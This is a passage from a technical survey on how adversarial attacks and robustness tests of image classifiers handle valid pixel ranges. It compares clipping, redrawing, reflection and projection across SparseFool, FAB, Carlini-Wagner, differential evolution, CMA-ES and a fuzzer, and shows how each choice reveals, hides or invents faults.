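The linear picture may also explain why clipping inside the loop did not help. If one value has the largest weight, $\ell_1$-DeepFool pushes it past the bound and clipping brings it back. In the next round, the same value probably still has the largest weight, so the attack pushes it again and makes no progress.

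### SparseFool: moving on when a value reaches its bound

SparseFool, the attack that Modas and colleagues built to solve this problem, includes the bounds in the linear calculation:

1. Choose the unused value with the largest weight, ignoring its sign.
2. Calculate the change that would reach the decision boundary by altering this value alone.
3. Clip the new value to the valid range.
4. If the image has not reached the decision boundary, set this value aside and return to the first step.

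Suppose an image has the values (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), the weights are (4, 2, 1) and the lead is 2. $\ell_1$-DeepFool would raise the first value by 0.5, to 1.3. Clipping reduces that value to 1.0, so the remaining rise of 0.2 removes only 0.8 of the lead. SparseFool keeps the first value at 1.0 after clipping and raises the second by 0.6, to 0.9, which removes the other 1.2.

SparseFool changes the values in the same order as the steepest $\ell_1$ step described earlier, but it stops when it reaches the estimated decision boundary instead of when the budget runs out.

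Real decision boundaries are curved, so one linear calculation is often not enough. In each round, SparseFool runs the ordinary Euclidean DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary, measures the weights there and solves the linear problem. If the label has not changed, it starts another round from the new image. The tester can set the target beyond the estimated boundary, which takes fewer rounds but changes more pixels.

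With the bounds built in, SparseFool fooled VGG-16 on all 4,000 ImageNet photographs tested. It changed a median of 0.18% of the pixels, or about 90. This is roughly five times the average for $\ell_1$-DeepFool without bounds, so the unbounded search made VGG-16 look much easier to fool than it was. SparseFool also fooled three other networks on every photograph, changing between 0.14% and 0.29% of the pixels.

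As a control, Modas and colleagues also set randomly chosen values to 0 or 255, matching SparseFool's median number of changes in each colour channel. This fooled VGG-16 on 18.2% of the photographs, a higher rate than $\ell_1$-DeepFool achieved after clipping, although the control changed more pixels.

SparseFool can use narrower bounds than the pixel range. In a test on 100 photographs with a ResNet-101, Modas and colleagues limited each value to within $\delta$ gray levels of its original. The attack always succeeded, and the number of changed pixels stayed almost constant above a $\delta$ of about 25. Like the October 2026 study of capped $\ell_1$ attacks, this result suggests that sparse attacks on ordinary classifiers do not need the extreme values that an unbounded search produces.

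### FAB: projecting onto the decision boundary within the box

FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, applies the same idea to the max, Euclidean and $\ell_1$ norms. It finds the nearest point that lies both on the estimated decision boundary and within the valid pixel range. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, contrast this with DeepFool, which moves to the nearest point on the estimated boundary and then clips. Clipping can move the image off that boundary again.

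Suppose an image has the values (0.9, 0.5), both weights are 1 and the lead is 0.4. Without bounds, the nearest boundary point in the Euclidean norm is (1.1, 0.7). Clipping changes this to (1.0, 0.7), which removes only 0.3 of the lead. FAB's projection gives (1.0, 0.8), which removes all of it. For an image with $d$ values, finding this point takes on the order of $d\log d$ operations, about as many as sorting the values.

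Sometimes no valid image lies on the estimated boundary. If the lead in this example were 0.7, raising both values to 1 would remove only 0.6 of it. FAB then moves to the box corner closest to the boundary, here (1, 1). In a real image, this sets every value with a non-zero weight to black or white.

The complete attack repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the nearest decision boundary from the gradients at the current image.
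2. Project both the current image and the original onto this boundary within the box.
3. Take a weighted average of the two results, which keeps the search close to the original.
4. Step slightly past the boundary and clip to the box.
5. If the label has changed, record the image if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original and continue.

The average in the third step needs no correction, because if both points are in the box and on the estimated boundary, so is every point on the line between them. The fourth step does clip, but only to correct a small overshoot.

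Croce and Hein found that FAB was stronger than DeepFool on an MNIST classifier trained to resist max-norm attacks, even without FAB's move back towards the original image. The two attacks still differed in both projection and averaging, so this comparison does not show how much the exact projection contributed.

### The tanh change of variables

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found a way to avoid out-of-range values altogether. They write each pixel value as

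$$v_i=\tfrac12\,(\tanh(w_i)+1)$$

and search over $w_i$, which can be any real number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, $v_i$ always lies between 0 and 1, and the search can use a standard optimiser that has no rule for bounds.

They compared this with placing the clipping operation inside the function that the optimiser minimises. There, a value that has gone well past its bound can get stuck, because small changes to it make no difference to the clipped image. Its gradient is zero, so the optimiser has no reason to bring it back. The tanh curve never becomes completely flat, but it comes close near the bounds. Its slope is

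$$\frac{dv_i}{dw_i}=2v_i(1-v_i).$$

The slope is 0.5 at mid-grey and about 0.0078, or 64 times smaller, at one grey level above black. Plain gradient descent multiplies by the slope twice, first when it calculates the gradient for $w_i$ and again when the change in $w_i$ alters the pixel. If the classifier is equally sensitive to both pixels, the nearly black one therefore moves about 1/4,096 as far per step as the mid-grey one.

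A pixel value of exactly 0 or 1 requires an infinite $w_i$, so programs have to start such pixels slightly inside the range. Suppose a program starts a black pixel at 0.0000005 and uses Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradient. Adam largely removes one of the two factors, but the black pixel still changes slowly. With steps of 0.01 in $w_i$, it needs about 450 steps to brighten by one grey level, while a mid-grey pixel moves by about 1.3 grey levels in the first step. A short search on an MNIST digit may therefore leave most of the background almost unchanged. With projection, a black pixel can brighten by a full step straight away.

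### Searches that learn from earlier samples

Some searches use no gradients and instead test a group of candidates, keep the better ones and use them to generate the next group. Repairing a candidate that leaves the valid pixel range during such a search therefore also affects later candidates.

Differential evolution is a common method of this kind. It keeps a population of candidates, and in each round it creates a challenger for every member:

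1. Choose three other members $a$, $b$ and $c$ at random.
2. Calculate the mutant $a+F(b-c)$, where $F$ is usually between 0 and 1.
3. Copy some values from the mutant and the rest from the current member. This step is called crossover.
4. Keep the challenger if it scores better than the current member.

The second step can easily produce values outside the valid range. With $F=0.5$ and pixel values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, the mutant has the value 1.2. *The importance of being constrained* (Kononova, Vermetten and colleagues, 2022) cites a result that each mutated value leaves the range with a probability of about $F/3$ while the population is evenly spread. For $F=0.5$, that is about one in six. If a mutant has 30 independent values, at least one is out of range more than 99% of the time.

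The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution to fool image classifiers. It represents each changed pixel by five numbers, two for position and three for colour. Modas and colleagues compared it with SparseFool on CIFAR-10. On a VGG-19 network, the one-pixel attack changed 0.15% of the pixels, against 1.07% for SparseFool, but it took about 103 seconds per image instead of 0.34.

### How often does differential evolution leave the range?

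The best measurements of bound handling in these searches come from general optimisation benchmarks, which use mathematical functions with known minima instead of images. An attack that changes one to six pixels has 5 to 30 variables, about as many as these functions, but a classifier's scores may behave quite differently.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Boundary Constraint Handling Methods on Differential Evolution*, Boks, Kononova and Wang (2021) combined 28 versions of differential evolution with 13 ways of handling the bounds and ran each combination 100 times on 24 functions of 30 variables. Even some of the best-performing combinations had to repair or penalise up to 93% of their candidates. At that rate, the repair rule helps determine where almost every tested point lies.

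The share of candidates that leave the range depends strongly on the function. Kononova and colleagues found that nearly all candidates left the range on one 30-variable function when they used L-SHADE, a version of differential evolution that adjusts its own settings and gradually shrinks its population. In *Patterns of Convergence and Bound Constraint Violation in Differential Evolution*, Mitran, Kononova and colleagues (2023) tested L-SHADE on 24 functions whose best point can lie close to a bound. On most of them, it produced out-of-range candidates only in the early rounds, but on three, about 10% of the mutated values were still out of range after 1,000 rounds.

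### Which repair works best?

Boks and colleagues ranked the 13 methods for each version of differential evolution and each of five groups of functions. Resampling, which discards the whole mutant and builds another from newly chosen members, most often ranked first. After 100 failed attempts, their program clipped the mutant. Kononova and colleagues did not test resampling, and clipping ranked first in their experiments.

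| Treatment of out-of-range values | Times ranked best by Boks and colleagues | Performance among five methods tested by Kononova and colleagues | Diversity of the population without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the whole mutant | 38 | not tested | not tested |
| Reflection | 11 | joint second | roughly constant |
| New value drawn from the whole range | 9 | fourth | usually falls |
| Clipping | 2 | first | usually rises |

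These results are less contradictory than they look. Boks and colleagues counted only first places among 13 methods, so second places earned no credit. They also tested many versions of differential evolution, whereas Kononova and colleagues based their performance ranking mainly on L-SHADE. Clipping had an advantage on one function, whose best point lies at a bound in every variable, but it still ranked first when Kononova and colleagues left that function out. On many functions, the choice of method made little difference.

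To explain the ranking, they measured how much each repair changes the direction of a step. Clipping shortens some parts of a step but never reverses them, and it usually preserved the direction better than the alternatives. Drawing a new value from the whole range changed the direction much more. Wrapping, which makes a value that goes past white continue from black, changed it most and performed worst.

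The last column of the table comes from a function that returns random scores, so only the search method affects the population. Diversity here means the average spread of the candidates' values. Clipping increases it by moving out-of-range values to opposite ends of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, an even split between the two ends has a variance of 1/4, compared with 1/12 for values drawn uniformly.

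In an earlier study that Kononova and colleagues cite, Padhye and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and attributed a loss of diversity to clipping. Both effects are possible. If the whole population moves towards the same bound because scores are better there, clipping gives many candidates exactly the same value, and their spread in that variable shrinks to zero. This could well happen in an image attack that works by turning particular pixels white.

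Kononova and colleagues conclude that nobody can reproduce the results of such a search unless its description includes the repair rule, which many of the recent papers they reviewed leave out. The rule also differs between software libraries. SciPy's version of differential evolution replaces an out-of-range value with a random one from the whole permitted interval, while the PyADE library clips it. Two testers who run differential evolution with the same settings may therefore be running different searches if they use different libraries.

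### CMA-ES and the trouble with simple repair

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, generates its candidates from a normal distribution:

$$x_k=m+\sigma\,y_k,\qquad y_k\sim\mathcal N(0,C).$$

Here $m$ is the centre of the search, $\sigma$ is the overall step size, and the matrix $C$ describes how far the search reaches in each direction. After scoring the candidates, the method moves $m$ towards the better half. It then adjusts $\sigma$ and $C$ to make steps like the successful ones more likely.

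Hansen (2016), in the tutorial *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, considers resampling (redrawing each invalid candidate until it is valid) sufficient if the best solution is not too close to the bounds. Hansen advises against repairing candidates, for example by clipping, and then using the repaired versions to update the search. The update formulas assume normally distributed steps, so updating with clipped steps can make the step size grow without limit or shrink too early.

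Hansen's alternative is to clip a copy of the candidate and add a penalty to its score:

$$f_{\text{search}}(x)=f(\operatorname{clip}(x))+\alpha\,\|x-\operatorname{clip}(x)\|_2^2.$$

In an image test, $f$ would be a score that falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. The classifier would receive only the clipped copy, which is a valid image, while the search would update using the raw sample $x$. The penalty grows with the distance of $x$ from the box, so it draws later samples back towards valid images.

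This works better than resampling for whole-image searches, because redrawing a whole MNIST digit almost never produces a valid image. Resampling's success in the 30-variable benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it would work in a search over all 784 pixels.

### A fuzzer that scales its steps to the bounds

Fuzzing is a software-testing method that runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs, called mutants. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, published in June, describe a fuzzer for image classifiers that uses the bounds in two ways. Each test has a specification, which gives a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for every input value and requires the label to stay the same. The fuzzer projects every mutant onto these limits by clipping each value to its interval. It also uses the width of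 the intervals to set the size of its steps:

$$\text{step}_i=s\,(u_i-l_i).$$

With $s=0.1$, a value can cross its interval in about ten steps, however wide it is. A simpler version averages the widths and uses the same step size for every value. Both versions choose among gradient steps, random noise and pushes towards the limits. When selecting starting points for further changes, they favour mutants that broke a specification or activated new parts of the network.

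The fuzzer tests many specifications for the same network at once. Zhang and Sui compared it with a sequential version that handles one input at a time and uses a fixed step size. They gave the batch versions 60 seconds per group of specifications and the sequential version 60 seconds per specification. The table gives the number of violations, which are mutants that changed the label.

| Benchmark | One input at a time | Batch, averaged step | Batch, step scaled to each value |
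|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 19,229 | 73,316 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14,562 | 60,242 | 61,527 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16,890 | 23,125 | 25,274 |

Most of the gain came from batching, which generated mutants 5 times as fast on the traffic signs and 34 to 40 times as fast on the other two benchmarks. Scaling each step to its own interval added only 2% to 9%. In repeated runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, Zhang and Sui found no significant difference between the two batch versions at the same batch size.

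The value of $s$ mattered more. On Tiny ImageNet, individual scaling found 27% more violations than the averaged step at $s=0.01$ and 38% more at $s=0.05$, but 16% fewer at $s=0.3$. The totals include many related mutants, because the fuzzer keeps altering inputs that have already broken a specification. The traffic-sign benchmark had at most 45 specifications, so its 75,208 violations represent far fewer independent weaknesses.

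A violation is a fault only if the mutant is a valid image, which depends on the pixel limits in the specification. When Zhang and Sui build a specification from an image $x$ and a max-norm budget $e$, they set the limits to $x_i-e$ and $x_i+e$. Their formulas do not restrict this interval to the valid pixel range. With a budget of 8 gray levels, a black pixel could therefore go down to −8, and the fuzzer would count a wrong label for that invalid image as a violation.

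The fuzzer can also read limits from files in VNNLib, a standard format for neural network verification problems, and it enforces them as written. If those limits stay within the valid pixel range, every mutant is valid.

The published results do not show whether the benchmarks cut their limits at the pixel range. If all images had the same budget and the intervals were not cut, every interval would have the same width, and the two batch versions would use identical steps. Cutting the intervals would halve the width at a boundary pixel and make its steps smaller. Zhang and Sui describe the CIFAR-100 intervals as relatively uniform and attribute the gains on Tiny ImageNet to dimensions with wider ranges. But widths can also vary because specifications have different budgets, or because a network rescales its colour channels differently. To find out whether the violations are valid images,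 a tester would have to compare the limits in the specification files with the numbers the network receives for black and white.

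## Which faults does each choice reveal, hide or invent?

If a search allows pixel values below black or above white, some of the faults it reports may be spurious. The methods that prevent this also change how often a test finds real faults, sometimes by a very large factor. Both effects can be shown with a single pixel.

### One pixel, four defects

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the tester adds uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2. Four hypothetical classifiers each have one defect that depends only on this pixel, and the correct label never changes. The table gives each classifier's failure rate.

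| The classifier fails if the pixel is | No remedy | Clipping | Redrawing | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near white (0.98 or above) | 30% | 30% | 6.7% | 10% |
| light grey (0.94 to 0.98) | 10% | 10% | 13.3% | 20% |
| pure white (exactly 1) | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| out of range (above 1.02) | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each entry follows from the distribution of the pixel's final value:

- With no remedy, the value is uniform between 0.7 and 1.1, so an interval of width $w$ has probability $w/0.4$. The near-white defect covers 0.98 to 1.1, which gives 0.12/0.4 = 30%. The light-grey defect gives 0.04/0.4 = 10%, and the out-of-range defect gives 0.08/0.4 = 20%.
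- Clipping moves all values above 1, which make up 0.1/0.4 = 25% of the draws, to exactly 1. The near-white defect gets these 25% plus the 5% of draws between 0.98 and 1.
- Redrawing makes the value uniform between 0.7 and 1, so an interval has probability $w/0.3$. This gives 0.02/0.3 = 6.7% for near white and 0.04/0.3 = 13.3% for light grey.
- Reflection folds the draws between 1 and 1.1 back onto the interval from 0.9 to 1, where they double the density. An interval there has probability $2w/0.4$, which gives 10% and 20%.

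Clipping finds the near-white defect more than four times as often as redrawing but finds the light-grey defect less often, and no remedy gives the most severe test for every defect.

Clipping and no remedy also give the same rate for the near-white defect, 30%. Without a remedy, 25 of those 30 percentage points come from values that no image can contain, whereas with clipping the same 25 points all come from pure white, which is a valid value.

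The out-of-range defect is spurious because the classifier labels every valid image correctly. A tester who does nothing to keep pixels in range would still report a failure rate of 20%.

### Pure white in an 8-bit image

The failure rates of zero for the pure-white defect depend on pixel values being continuous. If the tester rounds the finished image to 8 bits, every value from 254.5/255 upwards becomes pure white. The failure rate is then 25.5% with clipping, 0.65% with redrawing and 0.98% with reflection. An 8-bit file cannot store values above 255, so a tester who saves the image in that format has to apply some remedy.

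Drawing the noise in whole gray levels makes pure white about twice as likely as rounding does, because rounding gives the top gray level only half the width of the others. If the pixel starts at 230 and the change is between −51 and 51, redrawing leaves 77 equally likely whole levels, so pure white has a probability of 1/77, or 1.3%.

At such rates, a small test can easily miss the fault. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues draw 100 noisy samples per image. With redrawing and rounding, those samples would include at least one pure-white pixel only 48% of the time, but with clipping they almost always would.

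### Faults that need several pixels

These differences multiply if a fault depends on several pixels at once. The fault in the earlier example appears only when ten particular black pixels each brighten by at least half the budget $e$. The probability that a sample does this is $4^{-10}$ with clipping and $2^{-10}$, or 1,024 times higher, with redrawing. For a 95% chance of finding the fault, the tester needs about 3.1 million clipped samples or about 3,070 redrawn ones. Reflection needs the same number of samples as redrawing because both give the same distribution at a black pixel.

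The factor of 1,024 does not depend on how far the pixels have to rise. If each must rise by at least $te$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, the probability that a given black pixel does so is $(1-t)/2$ with clipping and $1-t$ with redrawing. If a fault appears only when $k$ black pixels all brighten by that much, redrawing therefore finds it $2^k$ times as often as clipping does.

Clipping-aware rescaling recovers a small part of this difference. In an all-black image, it multiplies the raw noise by about $\sqrt2$, which raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.32 for one pixel and to about one in 80,000 for ten. Some changes then exceed $e$, so rescaling this way is an option only if the budget is not in the max norm. Rauber and Bethge write that their exact rescaling made Foolbox's noise attacks more effective than binary search had, but they give no measurements.

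Suppose the fault lies elsewhere in the image and appears only when all ten pixels stay black. With continuous noise, the pixels all stay black on average once in 1,024 samples with clipping and never with redrawing or reflection. If the noise consists of whole gray levels from −8 to 8, this happens about once in 578 samples with clipping, once in 3.5 billion with redrawing and once in 2 trillion with reflection.

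A fault of this kind is plausible for MNIST. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) repeats an observation by Stutz and colleagues that the border pixels are black in every training image. Redrawing makes every border pixel at least slightly grey, while clipping leaves about half of them black in each sample.

Choosing between clipping and redrawing can decide whether a classifier fails almost always or almost never. Suppose an image of a digit has 600 black background pixels and the noise is uniform within 8 gray levels. Clipping raises the background's average brightness by 2 levels and redrawing raises it by 4, and these averages vary by only about 0.1 levels from sample to sample. A classifier that fails when the background brightens by more than 3 levels on average would therefore fail almost every test with redrawn noise but almost none with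 clipped noise.

### Can a remedy hide a fault completely?

With enough samples, clipping and redrawing both find any fault that fills an open region of the allowed set. Here, a region is open if, around each of its points, it contains every allowed point within some distance. This guarantee holds when the raw samples have a density $f$ that is positive throughout the ball and the budget is in the max, Euclidean or $\ell_1$ norm.

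1. Let $U$ be the open region where the classifier fails. The allowed set is convex and has an interior, so any point of $U$ can move slightly inwards without leaving $U$. Hence $U$ contains a small solid ball $W$ that lies strictly inside both the budget and the pixel range.
2. A raw sample lands in $W$ with probability $p=\int_W f(v)\,dv$. This is positive, because $f$ is positive and $W$ has a volume.
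3. Every point of $W$ is a valid image, so clipping and redrawing both leave it unchanged. With either remedy, a test lands in $W$ with probability at least $p$.
4. The probability that $n$ independent tests all miss $W$ is at most $(1-p)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

The third step works for any remedy that leaves valid samples unchanged, including reflection and projection. These remedies differ in how soon they find a fault, which can take far longer than any test would run. If a fault appears only when all 600 black pixels of a digit brighten, however slightly, clipping finds it with a probability of at most $2^{-600}$. Rejecting whole images hides every fault in practice for such a digit, because it almost never produces a test image.

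Redrawing is very unlikely to find a fault that occurs only at pure white, a pixel value of 1, because it has almost no chance of producing exactly that value. However, an ordinary neural network's scores change continuously with its input, so if the wrong label is clearly ahead at 1, it is also ahead slightly below 1, where redrawing can find the fault. A fault that occurs only at 1 requires a sudden jump in the scores, which could come from code that treats 255 (white in an 8-bit image) as a missing value, for example.

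The argument also applies only to random sampling. A search guided by gradients may never reach some regions, however long it runs. Its repair rule can add to this bias. In $\ell_1$ searches that use an approximate projection, for example, the projection keeps pulling the search away from the edge of the allowed set.

### Failure rate

The failure rate depends directly on the distribution of test images, so changing the remedy affects it more than it affects any other common measure. Zhang and colleagues' *PRBench* reports the success rate instead, in two forms. One is the average share of noisy samples that keep the correct label. The other is the share of images that pass a threshold, such as keeping the correct label in at least 90% of their samples.

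A threshold can turn a moderate difference between remedies into a different verdict. With the 90% threshold, the classifier with the near-white defect fails under clipping (30% failure rate) but passes under redrawing (6.7%). The classifier with the light-grey defect just passes under clipping (10%) but fails under redrawing (13.3%). With only 100 samples, chance could also reverse the verdict on the light-grey defect. A tester would need roughly 1,450 samples with each remedy to reliably tell failure rates of 10% and 13.3% apart.

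*PRBench* also suggests that the noise distribution matters more when the noise is stronger. The ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept the correct label for 97.64% of samples under uniform noise of radius 0.03 and for 96.04% under Laplace noise. At a radius of 0.12, the figures were 47.07% and 29.79%, so the gap grew from less than 2 percentage points to more than 17. If the choice of remedy follows the same pattern, it matters little for weak noise on photographs and more for strong noise.

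An average also depends on which images it includes. Zhang and colleagues average only over images that the classifier labels correctly without noise. They found that an earlier study's code had included misclassified images in one of these measures, and corrected this in their own experiments. Rejection can also remove images from the average, though less obviously, because images with many black or white pixels may produce no accepted samples.

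Some failure rates do not depend on how out-of-range pixel values are handled. In the study of medical images by Zhang and colleagues, the ResNet-18 scored lowest under motion blur, at 40.20%. Ordinary blur replaces each pixel with a positively weighted average of its neighbours, so it cannot push a value out of range.

### How many different faults?

A high failure rate can come from a single fault that the test triggers repeatedly. In the earlier example of the near-white defect, a pixel starts at 230 and changes by a whole number of gray levels from −51 to 51. The classifier fails at 250 or above, so there are six different faults, one at each value from 250 to 255.

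| | No remedy | Clipping | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 31% | 31% | 7.8% |
| Different failing values | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| Of these, valid | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average number of tests until the first failure | 3.2 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Average number of tests until all six faults appear | about 250 | about 235 | about 189 |

With clipping, 100 tests give about 31 failures, but about 26 of them are the same image, with the pixel at pure white. Clipping finds the first fault sooner than redrawing but takes longer to find them all. If out-of-range values were left uncorrected, the tester would count 32 different failing values, 26 of them spurious.

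In an image with thousands of pixels, two noisy samples are almost never identical, so the number of different failing images is a poor measure of how many faults the classifier has. The tester has to group failures by something else, such as the wrong label or the pixels responsible. Grouping them by how the perturbation looks is risky after clipping, because the perturbation can resemble the photograph, as Menn and colleagues describe. This could make unrelated faults look alike, especially in attacks that accept any wrong label.

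### The smallest failing perturbation

Many searches report the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, build the pixel range into the definition:

$$\min_{z\in[0,1]^d}\|z-x\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad g_j(z)\le0\ \text{ for some wrong label } j.$$

Here $g_j(z)$ is the original label's score minus label $j$'s score for the image $z$. They point out that the main attacks of the time only clipped their results to the valid pixel range.

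The earlier two-value example for FAB shows how much this can matter. The image is (0.9, 0.5), both weights are 1 and the correct label leads by 0.4.

| Method | Resulting point | Euclidean length | Is it a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the pixel range | (1.1, 0.7) | 0.283 | no, the point is not an image |
| Ignore the range, then clip | (1.0, 0.7) | 0.224 | no, the label is still correct |
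| Search within the range | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.316 | yes |

Both of the shorter lengths make the classifier look easier to fool than it is. But if a random change of 0.2 takes the 0.9 pixel to 1.1 and the tester clips it to 1, the classifier receives a change of only 0.1, so recording 0.2 would make it look harder to fool than it is.

A search can only show that the smallest failing perturbation is no longer than the one it found. For a lower limit, Hein and Andriushchenko divide the lead of the correct label by the fastest rate at which it can shrink near the image. For any chosen radius $R$, no perturbation shorter than

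$$\min\Big\{R,\ \min_j\, g_j(x)/s_j(R)\Big\}$$

can change the label. Here $s_j(R)$ is the maximum of $\|\nabla g_j\|_q$ over the ball of radius $R$ around the image, and $q$ is the norm that pairs with $p$ through $1/p+1/q=1$. They note that the maximum can be restricted to the part of the ball inside the pixel range. A maximum over a smaller set cannot be larger, so this restriction can only improve the guarantee. The guarantee also holds for every valid test image within that distance, whichever remedy produced it.

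In *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019) calculate a similar guarantee from linear limits on the network's scores. They first find the shortest perturbation that reaches such a limit. If it pushes some pixel values out of range, they fix those values at the bound and solve again for the others, which usually takes no more than five rounds. In the example above, this raises the guaranteed distance by 12%, from 0.283 to 0.316. They do not report how much the pixel range improves the guarantees on real images.

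The way a search enforces the range affects the length of the perturbation it finds, even among methods that return only valid images. Carlini and Wagner compared three methods on 1,000 MNIST examples: the tanh change of variables, clipping inside the function the optimiser minimises, and projection after each step. They combined each method with seven objectives, formulas that measure how close the classifier is to giving a chosen wrong label. The table gives the results for wrong labels of average difficulty, with the objective they found most effective and a weaker one.

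| | tanh | Clipping in the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best objective: success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best objective: average length | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Weaker objective: success rate | 44% | 63% | 74% |
| Weaker objective: average length of successes | 3.22 | 8.99 | 15.06 |

With the best objective, clipping gave perturbations about a fifth longer than projection did. Projection did about as well as tanh in this experiment, although Carlini and Wagner had warned that it can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the image without adjusting the momentum. The lengths for the weaker objective are hard to compare because they include only successes, and the methods succeeded on different numbers of examples.

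The smallest failing perturbation does not determine the failure rate. The light-grey defect begins 0.04 from the original pixel value and the near-white defect 0.08, so the light-grey defect is worse by distance. Redrawing and reflection give the same order, but clipping reverses it, with failure rates of 10% for the light-grey defect and 30% for the near-white one. Scher and Trügler (2022) argue more generally, in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, that the distance to the nearest failure is not a valid measure of robustness to accidental changes such as measurement errors. They model the likely perturbations for each application, and for each input if necessary, then estimate by random sampling how often the prediction changes. Their method suits only inputs with few dimensions, so they tested it on small datasets and a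 fog forecast for an airport. For images, the same reasoning favours a remedy that matches how the camera or software treats extreme values.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy counts an image as failed if the search finds even one fault within the budget. It is therefore less sensitive to the distribution of tests than the failure rate is, but it is wrong whenever the search reports a fault for an image that has none or misses every real fault for an image.

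Spurious faults make measured robustness too low. A classifier whose only defect is out of range is fully robust on valid images, but a search without bounds would still count the tested image as a failure. Clipping the finished perturbation can make measured robustness too high. In the $\ell_1$-DeepFool experiment, clipping cut the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 13%, although Modas and colleagues could fool the same network on every photograph with a search that respected the bounds.

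Carlini and Wagner's comparison shows a similar error among methods that all keep the image within the valid range. With a weaker objective, the attack failed on 56% of the examples with tanh, 37% with clipping and 26% with projection. A tester who used only this objective could mistake these failures for robustness, but with the best objective all three methods succeeded on every example. Croce and Hein likewise warn in their FAB paper that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate the smallest perturbation that makes the network fail, and therefore its robustness.

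An exact solver can show how many faults a search has missed, at least for small networks. Liu and colleagues trained a network for CIFAR-10 and restricted all perturbations to the pixel range, with a max-norm budget of 2/255.

| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 56.45% |
| Exact solver (MIPVerify) | 51.57% |
| Guarantee from linear limits | 43.41% |

The search missed faults in up to about 5% of the images, even though its projection is exact for the max norm. The guarantee underestimates robustness because it leaves out images for which the linear bounds are too loose to prove anything. For this network, out-of-range values explain none of the gap between the search and the solver.

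### Tests with and without clipping

Few studies seem to run the same test with and without clipping. In the $\ell_1$-DeepFool experiment, clipping had a very large effect for sparse perturbations. Mouton and colleagues also made this comparison and found a much smaller effect. None of the experiments described so far compares the failure rates of clipping and redrawing on the same classifier.

Mouton and colleagues tested whether networks with larger input margins are also more accurate on new images. An image's input margin is its distance to the nearest point where the label changes. They took 550 trained networks from a 2020 competition, divided into eight tasks, and averaged the margins of up to 5,000 training images for each network. They measured how closely the networks' ranking by average margin matched their ranking by test accuracy, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0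 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

DeepFool found each margin, with and without clipping after every step. A constrained margin was also tested, for which the search could move only along three to eight directions in which the training images vary most.

| Rank correlation with test accuracy | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary margin, average of eight tasks | 0.0943 | 0.0935 |
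| Constrained margin, average of eight tasks | 0.6605 | 0.6366 |
| Constrained margin, Fashion-MNIST task | 0.6004 | 0.4672 |

For the ordinary margin, clipping left the correlation almost unchanged on average and changed it by no more than 0.033 on any task. Mouton and colleagues explain that the nearest point where the label changes is usually very close to the original image, so the search seldom reaches the pixel bounds. The constrained search has to go further, and there clipping improved the correlation on six of the eight tasks and lowered it by about 0.01 or less on the other two.

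The largest change was on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothes on a black background. This fits the pattern for MNIST digits, where clipping affects many more pixels than in photographs, but Mouton and colleagues do not test this explanation.

These results concern only the order of the networks. If clipping lengthened every network's average margin by 10%, the correlation would not change. The small effect on the ordinary margin is therefore good evidence that clipping seldom changes which network looks more robust by this measure, but weak evidence about the size of the margins. It does not apply to failure rates under random noise.

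## What should be checked before a fault is reported?

When a test program finds a wrong label, the classifier has usually assigned it to an array of floating-point numbers in memory. The array counts as a fault only if it corresponds to a real image, stays within the perturbation budget and still shows the same thing as the original image. Each step in converting the array to a saved image can introduce errors. Some of these errors leave every pixel value in the valid range, so a range check alone does not detect them.

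### Normalised images have different bounds

Most programs normalise an image before it reaches the network. They subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, so black is no longer 0 and white is no longer 1. With the usual ImageNet figures for red, black becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229 = −2.12 and white becomes (1 − 0.485)/0.229 = 2.25. The last column of the table gives the grey levels that remain if a tester mistakenly clips the normalised array to between 0 and 1.

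| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Valid range after normalisation | Gray levels left by the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 to 2.25 | 124 to 182 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.04 to 2.43 | 116 to 173 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.80 to 2.64 | 104 to 161 |

The mistake turns black into a brownish grey and white into a light beige, and each channel keeps less than a quarter of its range. The classifier may then fail because the image has lost contrast, and the tester would blame the noise. A test run with a perturbation of zero exposes the mistake, because correct clipping leaves an unaltered image unchanged.

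The budget needs the same conversion. Eight gray levels are 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale but 0.137 in normalised red. A program that applies 0.031 to the normalised values allows red to change by only 1.8 gray levels, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

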